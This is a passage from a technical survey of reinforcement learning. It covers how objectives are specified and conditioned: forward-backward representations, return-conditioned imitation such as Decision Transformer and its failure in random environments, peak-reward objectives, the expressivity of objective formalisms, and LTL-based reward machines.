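On the real robot, one policy carried out all three kinds of instruction without retraining, and it recovered from large disturbances. During training, Li and colleagues added two terms to the requested reward, one for resembling recorded human movement and another for respecting limits such as the range of each joint. When told to move as fast as possible, the policy therefore balances speed against both terms.

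In simulation, returns on reward tasks fell as conditions became more realistic. An idealised version, with complete information and fixed physics, earned an average return of 299. The version for the real robot, which has only its own sensor history, earned 222 under varying physics and 207 in a second simulator. Between the first two settings, return fell by about a quarter, while error in following motions rose by only 2%. When the formula gives a poor $z$ for a pose or a motion, Li and colleagues search for a better one through a few trials in simulation, leaving the networks unchanged. This improves the result, but it is no longer zero-shot.

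The inputs to $B$ impose a stricter limit. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the G1 controller's backward map receives only the robot's own joints and body parts. A reward that depends on a cube, a door or a contact force isn't a function of those inputs, so no $z$ can express an instruction such as "put the cube in the tray". *I-BFM* (2026) therefore adds the motion of objects and their contacts to the model, so that rewards can depend on them. *P-BFM* (2026) handles uneven ground by using the reward to determine $z$ and leaving foot placement to a policy that also perceives the terrain.

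Adding everything to $B$ makes the model's task harder, because it has to predict how every policy will affect every added variable. For large problems, Touati and colleagues recommend restricting $B$ to the variables that rewards will depend on. In earlier work by Touati and Ollivier, $F$ received camera images while $B$ received only the agent's position. This covered rewards that depended on position, linearly or not, but the designer again had to decide beforehand which variables would matter.

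## Asking a policy for a better outcome than it has seen

An instruction can also be a score, such as "earn a total of 10". Every recorded episode earned some return, so hindsight relabelling can always use that return as the label. A network learns to imitate the recorded actions given the return that followed them, and the user then requests a high return. Nobody has to choose a target state, and the basic method needs no value function. However, the highest recorded returns may be partly due to luck, and the network has no examples of returns above them.

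### Upside-down reinforcement learning and Decision Transformer

Schmidhuber set out the principles in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). The name refers to a swap of inputs and outputs. A value function takes an action and predicts a return, while an upside-down agent takes a desired return and outputs an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, developed a practical algorithm with commands of the form "earn this return in this many steps":

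1. Collect episodes with random actions, and keep those with the highest returns.
2. Pick a random step from a stored episode, and work out the return and the number of steps from there to the end.
3. Train the network to output the action taken at that step, given the state and those two numbers.
4. Find the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of the returns of the best stored episodes. Request returns between $M$ and $M + S$, store the new episodes, and go back to step 2.

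During an episode, the agent subtracts each reward from the return it still has to obtain. Step 4 raises the requested return gradually, so the agent never has to go far beyond the returns it has already achieved, and each success adds an example at the higher level. On a lunar-landing task, one trained agent's returns had a correlation of 0.98 with the requested returns.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to offline data using a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The network reads a sequence of recent states, actions and returns still to come, and predicts the next action. It averaged 74.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline algorithm. It also copes well with late rewards. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward to the end of each episode, Decision Transformer's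 scores on three datasets changed little, while CQL's fell below 10.

Much of this performance may come from imitating the best data. Across eight datasets, plain imitation of the top 10% of the data scored 57 on average, and Decision Transformer scored 55. Decision Transformer did clearly better on Atari games, where data was scarce and the poorer episodes still contained useful information.

### A lucky ten

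Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 5. The agent that produced the training data chose each half the time. Every episode with a reward of 10 was a gamble, so a policy trained on these episodes and asked for 10 always gambles, and its average reward is 1.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, a policy asked for return $g$ chooses action $a$ with probability

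$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. For a request of 10, the gamble gets $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$. In a sense the policy has done what it was told, because its chance of earning 10 has doubled from 5% to 10%. But the user wanted a high average. More data would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

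Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, but someone with an extremal objective doesn't know to ask for 5. In some cases, no requested value produces the best policy. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent chose the bad one 90% of the time. Episodes with a reward of 1 are then split equally between the two actions, so a policy asked for 1 averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9.

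Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that imitation conditioned on an outcome reliably achieves that outcome only if knowing it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. The result applies to final states as well as returns, so imitation conditioned on a goal state can fail in the same way.

Their method, ESPER, changes the labels. It sorts episodes into clusters that help to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's random responses, and labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe choice the label 5, so the highest label would belong to the better action. Paster and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks involving chance, where the best possible average is 1:

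| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

They point out that the usual benchmarks hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so.

### Why imitating successes can make a policy worse

Even without requests for lucky returns, imitation need not improve a policy that already follows several commands. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analysed methods that label each recorded action with an outcome that followed it, such as a state or a reward level, and then imitate the action given that label. The probability of reaching outcome $e$ in the discounted future, after action $a$ in state $s$, is itself a Q-value, meaning the expected return of the action. The reward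 is $1-\gamma$ times the chance that the current state achieves $e$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(a \mid s, e) \;\propto\; Q^{\beta}(s, a, e)\;\beta(a \mid s).$$

Imitation therefore averages the policies for all commands into one policy $\beta(a \mid s)$, because the training data mixes episodes collected under every command. It then gives more weight to actions that are more likely to produce $e$. This reweighting never makes the averaged policy worse at $e$, but the averaging can undo what the agent had learned about each command.

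Suppose the agent in the puck task already plays optimally for the three equally frequent commands "slot 1", "slot 2" and "either slot". For "either slot", it aims at the divider and hits each slot half the time. Averaged over the commands, it makes each of its three throws a third of the time. For "either slot", these throws have success rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Reweighting by these rates makes the agent aim at the divider only 45% of the time, so its success rate drops from 100% to 78%. For "slot 1", reweighting lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. If the agent keeps collecting data and imitating it, it ends up aiming at the divider for every command. Success on "either slot" returns to 100%, but success on each single slot keeps falling towards 50%.

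Eysenbach and colleagues correct for the averaging by also learning the averaged policy, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, and dividing by it:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, e) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\;\beta(a \mid s, e).$$

The ratio is proportional to the Q-value, so it reweights each command's own policy instead of the mixture. In the puck task, the three optimal policies would not change.

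Their proof that this normalised version converges to a near-optimal policy assumes finitely many states, actions and commands, and perfect learning in every round. It also assumes that an episode collected under one command is relabelled as an example for another only if the policies for the two commands would have produced it with probabilities within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ of each other. The remaining loss is then at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This guarantee is weak over long horizons. At $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 49, while discounted rewards of at most 1 per step total at most 50.

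Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments, which therefore test the normalisation but not the full method behind the proof. Normalisation improved the median result by only 3% on five standard goal-reaching tasks, but by 149% when they skewed the recorded actions and by 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. Ordinary imitation may therefore look better on benchmarks with balanced data than it would elsewhere. If the user cares about only one outcome, a simpler remedy is to collect all new data under that command, so that there is nothing to average.

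### How much one round of imitation gains

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out the gain for a single yes-or-no definition of success. In each state, imitating the successful episodes raises the chance of success by a proportion of at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a) \text{ over the recorded actions}}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a) \text{ over the recorded actions}}\right)^2.$$

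Imitating successes exactly never lowers the success rate, but the gain may be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement possible from always choosing the better action.

To apply this to returns, someone has to decide which episodes count as successes. Russo's faithful method scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with that probability, much as the success-state construction does for single rewards. The success rate then equals the average scaled return. A common alternative is to count every return above a threshold as a success. In the gambling example, the choice has a large effect:

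| Episodes the policy imitates | Chance of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 3.00 |
| Successes drawn with probability payoff/10 | 17% | 4.33 |
| Payoff above 4 | 9% | 4.64 |
| Payoff above 6 | 100% | 1.00 |

A moderate threshold does better than the faithful labels because it separates the two actions more sharply. But a threshold just above the safe payoff selects only lucky gambles. Russo found the same pattern in an example with 100 actions: raising the threshold helped up to a point, then made the policy worse than the one that produced the data. The faithful labels avoid this risk and can be applied repeatedly, and a second round would reduce the chance of gambling to 4%.

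### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return-conditioned imitation succeeds under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, with each step departing from its usual result with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A proportion $\alpha$ or more of the recorded episodes from each starting state must have earned the requested return. The agent must also subtract the rewards it has received from the request as it goes. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return over $H$ steps then falls short of the request by at most

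$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so requesting the best possible return produces an optimal policy if some recorded episodes achieved that return. Small amounts of randomness matter more as episodes get longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, but over 100 steps the bound is 120, more than the largest possible return.

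The condition on $\alpha$ can be hard to meet even in a deterministic world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two states. In the better one, the right action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded agent takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse one, the right action gives 0.5, and the agent takes it half the time. A total of 3 requires three right actions in the better state (a chance of 1 in 1,000) or six in the worse one (1 in 64). Most episodes that reached 3 therefore went to the worse state, and a policy asked for 3 usually goes there too. The policy favours the better state only when asked for more than half the maximum, and over 20 steps fewer than one episode in ten billion reaches that total.

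A method that learns values step by step doesn't need such an episode. It can combine good actions from different episodes, as long as each action appears in the data. Return-conditioned imitation generally can't do this, because its labels describe whole episodes.

Experiments support this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks around a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so almost no episode had a positive return, and neither Decision Transformer nor RvS, a similar method with a small ordinary network, learned to earn one. Both did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. On D4RL, value-based methods scored higher on most datasets, and by a wide margin in AntMaze. Return-conditioned imitation was competitive on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning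 a pen, where the data was good but covered few situations.

### Requests above the best recorded return

In the gambling example, the data has no examples for a request of 12, so the formula for the policy becomes 0 divided by 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective places no constraint on behaviour so far outside the data. The network still outputs an action, which depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

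Extrapolation can work when the environment has a regular structure. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a ball that goes faster the harder the agent hits it. Chen and colleagues found that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, Decision Transformer could achieve a higher return than any recorded episode when asked for one, which goes beyond what one can request with a substitute goal. But they say only that the method is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

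*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested requests for high returns on three walker datasets. RvS handled them well on the two better datasets. On the third, where most episodes had low returns, its performance dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point. Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady on all three.

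Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was steady because it could ignore the request. It takes the return and the state as separate inputs, and its attention layers can give the return little weight. When they merged the two into one input, the obtained return followed the request closely, but fell rapidly when the request went outside the range of the data. The original model's steadiness is therefore not evidence that it can achieve the requested return. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users generally start Decision Transformer with a request above the theoretical maximum, perhaps because this steadiness makes inflated requests fairly harmless.

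Nguyen and colleagues aimed to make it safe to request high returns, without expecting the policy to achieve them. They trained more often on high-return episodes. For RvS, they also added random positive amounts to the return labels of the best episodes while keeping the recorded actions as targets, so that a request for an impossible return would produce roughly the best behaviour in the data. Average performance on the D4RL locomotion tasks rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer.

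Newer tests show that the requested return can have little effect even within the range of the data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, varied the requested return in steps of 100 and ran several Decision Transformer variants for 30 episodes at each level. They found large gaps between requested and obtained returns, and on the cheetah task, changing the request had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect match on that task, perhaps because their data came from an agent at many stages of training and so included behavior that led to both low and high returns.

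Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a learned Q-function to the imitation. During training, it randomly raises or lowers the requested return and penalizes the policy if a higher request leads to an action with a lower Q-value. The Q-function learns from actions that the policy chooses under raised requests. On D4RL, obtained returns followed requested returns much more closely than with earlier methods, and overall performance was competitive. The same model could also make the cheetah run at different specified speeds when only the requested return was changed.

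They also proved that, as the request grows without limit, the policy approaches the action with the highest Q-value, assuming that the data covers every action and the Q-function stays fixed. A very large request then means "as much as possible", which is what an extremal objective needs. But the Q-function now determines the best action, so the method loses the original advantage of not needing one, and the result is only as good as the Q-function's estimates.

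### Molecules and focus regions

Drug designers want molecules that score highly on several properties at once, such as binding to a target protein and being easy to make. These properties often conflict, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations of values are possible. *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (Roy, Bacon et al., 2023) lets the user specify the trade-off between properties without specifying their values.

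A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. To handle several properties, researchers usually reward a weighted sum of them and give the network the weights as input. This can miss balanced compromises. For example, if the only molecules available score (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on two properties, equal weights give sums of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.5, and no other weights rank the balanced molecule first.

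Roy and colleagues instead give the network a direction $d$ in the space of property scores. The goal is a focus region, a cone around that direction. If $r$ is the list of a molecule's scores, then

$$R_d(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_k r_k & \text{if the cosine of the angle between } r \text{ and } d \text{ is at least } 0.98,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cone extends about 11 degrees on each side of the direction. For two equally important properties, it includes molecules whose higher score is up to about 1.5 times the lower one. The cone constrains only the ratio of the scores, so (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie at its centre. The sum in the reward favours higher values, so the second molecule receives twice the reward of the first. A cone goal therefore always rewards higher scores, whereas a threshold goal gives no incentive to improve a design that already meets it. The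 user also never has to guess an attainable value.

Roy and colleagues reduce the reward at the edge of the cone to 20% of its level at the centre, to keep molecules away from the edge. They also use hindsight relabelling, so a molecule that misses its cone becomes an example for the direction in which it actually lies.

They compared cones with weighted sums on two to four properties, including drug-likeness and predicted binding. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the user's instruction, and the molecules' average distance from a set of ideal reference points (lower is better).

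| Properties | Correlation, weights | Correlation, cones | Distance, weights | Distance, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.909 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.893 | 0.370 | 0.303 |

The cone method gave more control than the weighted method in every case, and it produced higher-scoring sets of molecules when there were three or four properties to optimize. When Roy and colleagues blocked off parts of the score space to rule out some compromises, the weighted method's molecules clustered at the extremes, while the cone method still produced molecules across the whole range.

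The advantage in control comes partly from the evaluation, which discarded molecules that fell outside the requested cone before scoring the method. The share that landed inside, called goal-reaching accuracy, would show how much this filtering matters. The paper plots that share during training but gives no final figure.

Some cones contain no molecules, so every attempt to reach them earns zero reward and the network produces molecules at random. Roy and colleagues therefore keep a table of directions and, after the first quarter of training, train less often on those that no molecule has come close to. With three or four properties, accuracy rose immediately and kept improving. But the table grows exponentially with the number of properties, so they proposed training a second GFlowNet to choose directions. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*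 (2024), which includes the molecule study, still listed this as future work a year later.

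## Objectives that are not a sum of rewards

Suppose a jumping robot is judged only by the highest point it reaches. Over three steps, one policy keeps the robot's body at a height of 3, and another reaches heights of 0, 8 and 0. If the reward is the height at each step, the first policy has the larger sum, 9 against 8, although the second has the higher peak. Squaring the heights puts the second policy ahead, 64 to 27, but a robot that stayed at 3 for eight steps would score 72, more than the second policy's 64.

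A substitute goal suits this objective better than it suits total height, but the goal can't be higher than the highest recorded jump. The success-state conversion and forward-backward representations both assume an additive objective, so neither applies to the instruction as written.

### Rewarding each new record

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, turn the peak back into a sum. They add the highest value so far, $h_t$, to the state, and reward only improvements on it:

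$$\text{reward}_t = \max(0,\; r_t - h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \max(h_t, r_t).$$

If $h$ starts at 0, heights of 2, 5, 4 and 8 give rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 3, which add up to the peak of 8. The two policies above now earn 3 and 8. Any standard algorithm can maximise this sum, and Nägele and colleagues prove that its expected value equals the expected peak, even when the environment is random. The same approach works for the lowest reward, the average and several other functions of the rewards, though each requires adding a few numbers to the state.

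The agent also needs $h$ to choose well. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, give an example in which the agent first gets a reward of 6 and then chooses between two lotteries. One pays 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the other pays 9 or 7. Because the agent already has 6, its peak can't be lower than that, so the first lottery gives an expected peak of $(12 + 6)/2 = 9$ and the second gives 8. Without the earlier reward, the second lottery would be better, with an expected peak of 8 against 6.

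Earlier methods did not account for this. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sum in the usual value equation with a maximum, because in drug discovery only the best molecule found matters. In the lottery example, the new equation takes the larger of 6 and each lottery's average, which gives values of 6 and 8 and leads to the wrong choice. The equation is exact only when nothing is random. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends such equations to many other ways of combining rewards without enlarging the state, but leaves a full treatment of randomness to future work.

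Another problem is that rewards for improvement no longer add up exactly to the total improvement once a discount applies, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that reaches a height of 3 at once and 8 ten steps later earns $3 + 5 \times 0.35 = 4.7$, while a robot that reaches 5 at once and stays there earns 5. In tasks with a fixed end, the designer can avoid this by leaving out the discount.

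### Experiments with peak objectives

Veviurko and colleagues train an agent to maximise the expected value of $\max(r_1, \gamma r_2, \gamma^2 r_3, \dots)$, where the discount makes a late peak count for less than an equal one earlier. The state includes the best reward so far, divided by $\gamma$ at every step to keep it comparable with future rewards. They adapted PPO and TD3 to this objective.

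In Veviurko and colleagues' maze tasks, a ball had to reach a goal, and cells along the way gave larger rewards the closer they were to it. When every cell gave a reward, ordinary algorithms could learn the task. When only every third or fourth cell did, they tended to settle on a rewarded cell short of the goal, but the versions that maximised the peak reward still learned to reach it. An agent that maximises a sum can keep collecting the reward at such a cell, whereas one that maximises the peak gains nothing by staying. The researchers had tuned the rewards for the ordinary algorithms, which makes the result more convincing. When they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, their method still solved the maze, while the version of Gottipati and colleagues was highly inconsistent.

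They also tested TD3 on pushing and sliding a puck with a simulated arm, using the distance to the target as a penalty. The ordinary version failed completely, but the peak version learned both tasks. This is good evidence that peak rewards can help an agent reach goals. But the target was known in every task, so the experiments don't show how far the arm could slide a puck if asked to slide it as far as possible.

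Nägele and colleagues tested objectives whose best value nobody knew beforehand. In one task, the agent rewrites ZX-diagrams, graphs that represent quantum processes, to have as few nodes as possible. The usual reward is the reduction in nodes at each step, so its sum depends only on the final diagram. The peak version rewards the smallest diagram found at any point, and doesn't penalise an agent for making a diagram temporarily larger. Ordinary PPO needed about twice as many training steps as the peak version to reach the best performance. On five tasks of preparing quantum states, the peak version's average performance during training was 3% to 62% higher, but it made no difference on five tasks of finding error-correcting codes. It also learned slowly at first when episodes lasted hundreds of steps, perhaps because an agent that starts by making things worse gets no reward for almost the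 whole episode.

A pure peak objective depends only on the highest reward reached. When Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to maximise its discounted peak reward, it fired its engines aggressively and flew erratically. Nägele and colleagues used the same lander but kept the ordinary landing reward and subtracted a penalty for the highest speed reached. Their agent balanced landing well with limiting its top speed better than an agent penalised for its squared speed at every step.

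The peak can also be the best result across separate attempts. If the user keeps the best of seven attempts, the earlier gamble with a one-in-ten chance of 10 gives 5.2 on average, which beats the certain 5. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies this objective, which is common in code generation and theorem proving. It proves that policies based only on the current state are generally not enough to act optimally, that a compact addition to the state restores optimality, and that learning requires more data than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

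### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

A plain sum of rewards misses many objectives besides a peak. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat an objective as a ranking of all policies, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. This is stricter than requiring only the same best policy. They chose it because training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

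They settled all 289 ordered pairs. Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can:

- **Limit average rewards** use the average reward per step over an infinite run.
- **Linear temporal logic (LTL)** uses the probability that a trajectory satisfies a formula such as "eventually A" or "never C".
- **Reward machines** let the discounted reward depend on a finite record of what has happened so far.
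- **Regularised rewards** add a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as a bonus for acting randomly.
- **Outer nonlinear rewards** apply a function to the expected return, for instance to check whether it exceeds a threshold.

LTL and ordinary discounted rewards can also each express objectives that the other can't. In a deterministic world, a policy that doesn't randomise produces one trajectory, and an LTL formula is either true or false of it. LTL therefore gives such policies only two possible scores and can't rank three of them in strict order. "Slide the puck as far as possible" requires such a ranking for slides of 50, 60 and 80 centimetres. Discounted rewards can't reproduce the sudden changes in LTL value that a small change in policy can cause. If a robot that never enters area C starts entering it with a probability of one in a million per step, its discounted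 return hardly changes, but its probability of satisfying "never C" over an infinite run falls from 1 to 0.

Another counterexample concerns the objective "reach A with a probability of at least 50%", with no credit for doing better. Suppose a robot chooses once between A and B, and goes to A with probability $p$. All policies with $p \ge 0.5$ should tie, and they should beat all the others. Now suppose the objective is the average of some score $f$ given to each trajectory. The policy's value is then

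$$p\,f(A) + (1-p)\,f(B).$$

Since $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$ must tie, $f(A)$ must equal $f(B)$. But then $p = 0$ also ties with them, which contradicts the objective. The argument holds for any score, including the peak reward, so adding memory to the state does not remove the problem. Outer nonlinear rewards avoid this problem by applying the threshold after taking the average. A simple reward for A would produce $p = 1$, which also satisfies the request, so in practice the difference matters mainly when A conflicts with another aim.

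Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They proved the expressiveness results, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement, and they list the lack of a proper study of it as a limitation. Some of the most expressive formalisms also depend on impractical constructions. One of them needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 400 for a world with ten states and four actions. The comparison covers only policies that depend only on the current state, so not all of its results carry over to agents with memory.

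### Objectives about the whole distribution of states

Some objectives concern how a policy divides its time. A robot might have to cover a floor evenly, or spend its time in the same places as a human demonstrator. Such an objective, called a general utility, is a function $f(M^\pi)$ of the successor measure. An additive objective is the special case in which $f$ is a weighted sum with the rewards as weights.

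Even coverage is usually measured by entropy, $-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. Entropy is largest when all shares are equal. No fixed reward function can make even coverage the only optimal behavior. If one of two rooms gives more reward, the best policy stays there, and if both give the same reward, staying in one room is as good as dividing the time between them. The usual measure for matching demonstrations is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

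In February 2026, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues adapted forward-backward representations to these objectives in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, because the original method may learn only deterministic policies. These are enough for additive objectives, which always have a deterministic optimal policy, but not for general utilities. For example, the aim might be to use two actions equally often in a world with one state. For any reward vector, the original method picks the action with the higher value, so its policy has an entropy of 0. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss would give the maximum entropy, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

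The soft version adds a bonus for randomness during training. Instead of always taking the best action, the policy for $z$ chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi_z(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(F(s,a,z)^\top z + \text{expected future randomness}\big).$$

In the two-action world, $z = 0$ gives each action a probability of one half, and a value difference of 0.85 gives a 70–30 split. Bagatella and colleagues rescale $z$ to a length between 0 and 1. Its direction then specifies the task, and its length specifies how deterministic the policy is.

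They prove that, with exact training, the learned family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable general utility. The theorem doesn't say how to find its $z$, and in practice a complete family would need infinitely many dimensions. For an additive reward, the usual formula still gives $z$. For other objectives, the method searches:

1. Draw 1,024 vectors $z$ at random.
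2. Estimate how the policy for each $z$ would distribute its time.
3. Compute the objective for each estimate, and keep the best $z$.

The search needs no further training and no trials in the environment, but it is "zero-shot" only in a looser sense than usual. Step 2 can reweight recorded states using $F$ and $B$, or use a separate generative model, trained beforehand, to produce the states a policy would visit.

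Bagatella and colleagues ran their first test in a simple world where the agent's first action determines where it stays for good. The table shows scores from three training runs, and both methods used the generative model.

| Objective | Original | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Additive reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitate a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
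| Explore evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Satisfy a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust objective | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | **0.68** | **0.89** |

The soft version did best on tasks where randomness is useful, although its result on the constrained task varied greatly between runs. Accurate estimates of which states each policy visits were just as important. When the soft version used reweighted states instead of the generative model, it averaged 0.63, below the original method with the generative model.

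On the walker, cheetah, quadruped and maze, the soft version did about as well as the original on additive rewards when it used little randomness. For exploration, the walker's score rose from 9.9 to 18.0 when the objective was the entropy of states and actions together, but from 12.6 to 14.0 when it was the entropy of states alone. In the maze, there was no clear difference for states alone. A more random policy has more varied actions almost by definition, so the results for states alone better indicate how well a robot covers a space.

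### Ordered tasks

"Visit A, then B, and never enter C" depends on the order of events. A target state can't express this, because a robot standing at B may or may not have visited A first. A reward based only on the robot's current position fails for the same reason. In LTL, the instruction is

$$\mathbf{F}(A \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,B) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg C,$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathbf{X}$ "from the next step" and $\mathbf{G}$ "always".

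Software can translate such a formula into a reward machine. This one has four states: A still to be visited, A visited, finished and failed. Visiting A moves the machine from the first state to the second. Visiting B then finishes the task and gives a reward of 1, but entering C before then means failure. The policy receives the machine's state along with the robot's, so it can choose actions based on what remains to be done. The peak objective has the same remedy, except that the missing history there was the highest value so far.

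Training a policy on each new reward machine would be slow. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by combining skills learned beforehand. In the paper's example, a robot has to go to a button and then to a cylinder without entering any blue region.

1. Before any task is known, the agent learns a goal-conditioned value function for each kind of place. Its state also records whether it has entered a blue region on the way.
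2. Given a formula, a planner works out which transition of the reward machine leads towards the reward and which ones lead to failure.
3. For each state of the machine, the Boolean Task Algebra combines the learned value functions into a skill, here "reach a button without having entered blue".
4. The robot follows that skill until the machine changes state, then switches to the next one.

Without the record in step 1, "button and not blue" would only require the robot to finish outside the blue regions, so it could cross one on the way.

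Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the robot will complete the task if the world is deterministic and every transition of the machine is achievable from every state. It may do so inefficiently, because each skill is directed only at the current part of the task. If one button is 2 steps from the robot and 20 from the cylinder, and another is 5 steps from both, the robot chooses the first and takes 22 steps instead of 10.

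In an office grid world, the agent practised its skills for 100,000 steps and then performed near-optimally on four ordered tasks it had not trained on, such as delivering coffee without breaking any decorations. Ordinary Q-learning never learned the hardest of them, despite training directly on the tasks for 400,000 steps. Q-learning that started from the combined skills gave the best results. In a video game with image inputs, the combined policies were close to optimal on average, but on the two hardest tasks, small errors in the skills sometimes accumulated and caused failure.

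Newer methods train one policy to follow formulas directly. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tests such a policy on complex formulas it has not seen, some with long sequences and many things to avoid. Some of these tasks never end, such as patrolling several places. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) points out that an earlier method, LTL2Action, can't learn endless tasks because it gives a positive reward only when the whole formula is satisfied. The newer tests instead count how many rounds the agent completes in 1,000 steps.

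Handling one subgoal at a time can still fail when an early choice is irreversible. In an example from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), an agent has to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Both rooms contain a parcel, but each has only one tool, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from leaving. An agent that sees only the first subgoal, "fetch a parcel", has to guess which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time. The paper's method, SemLTL, uses the whole LTL formula and quickly learned the optimal policy. Skill Machines would have the same trouble, because the belts violate their assumption that every transition is always achievable.
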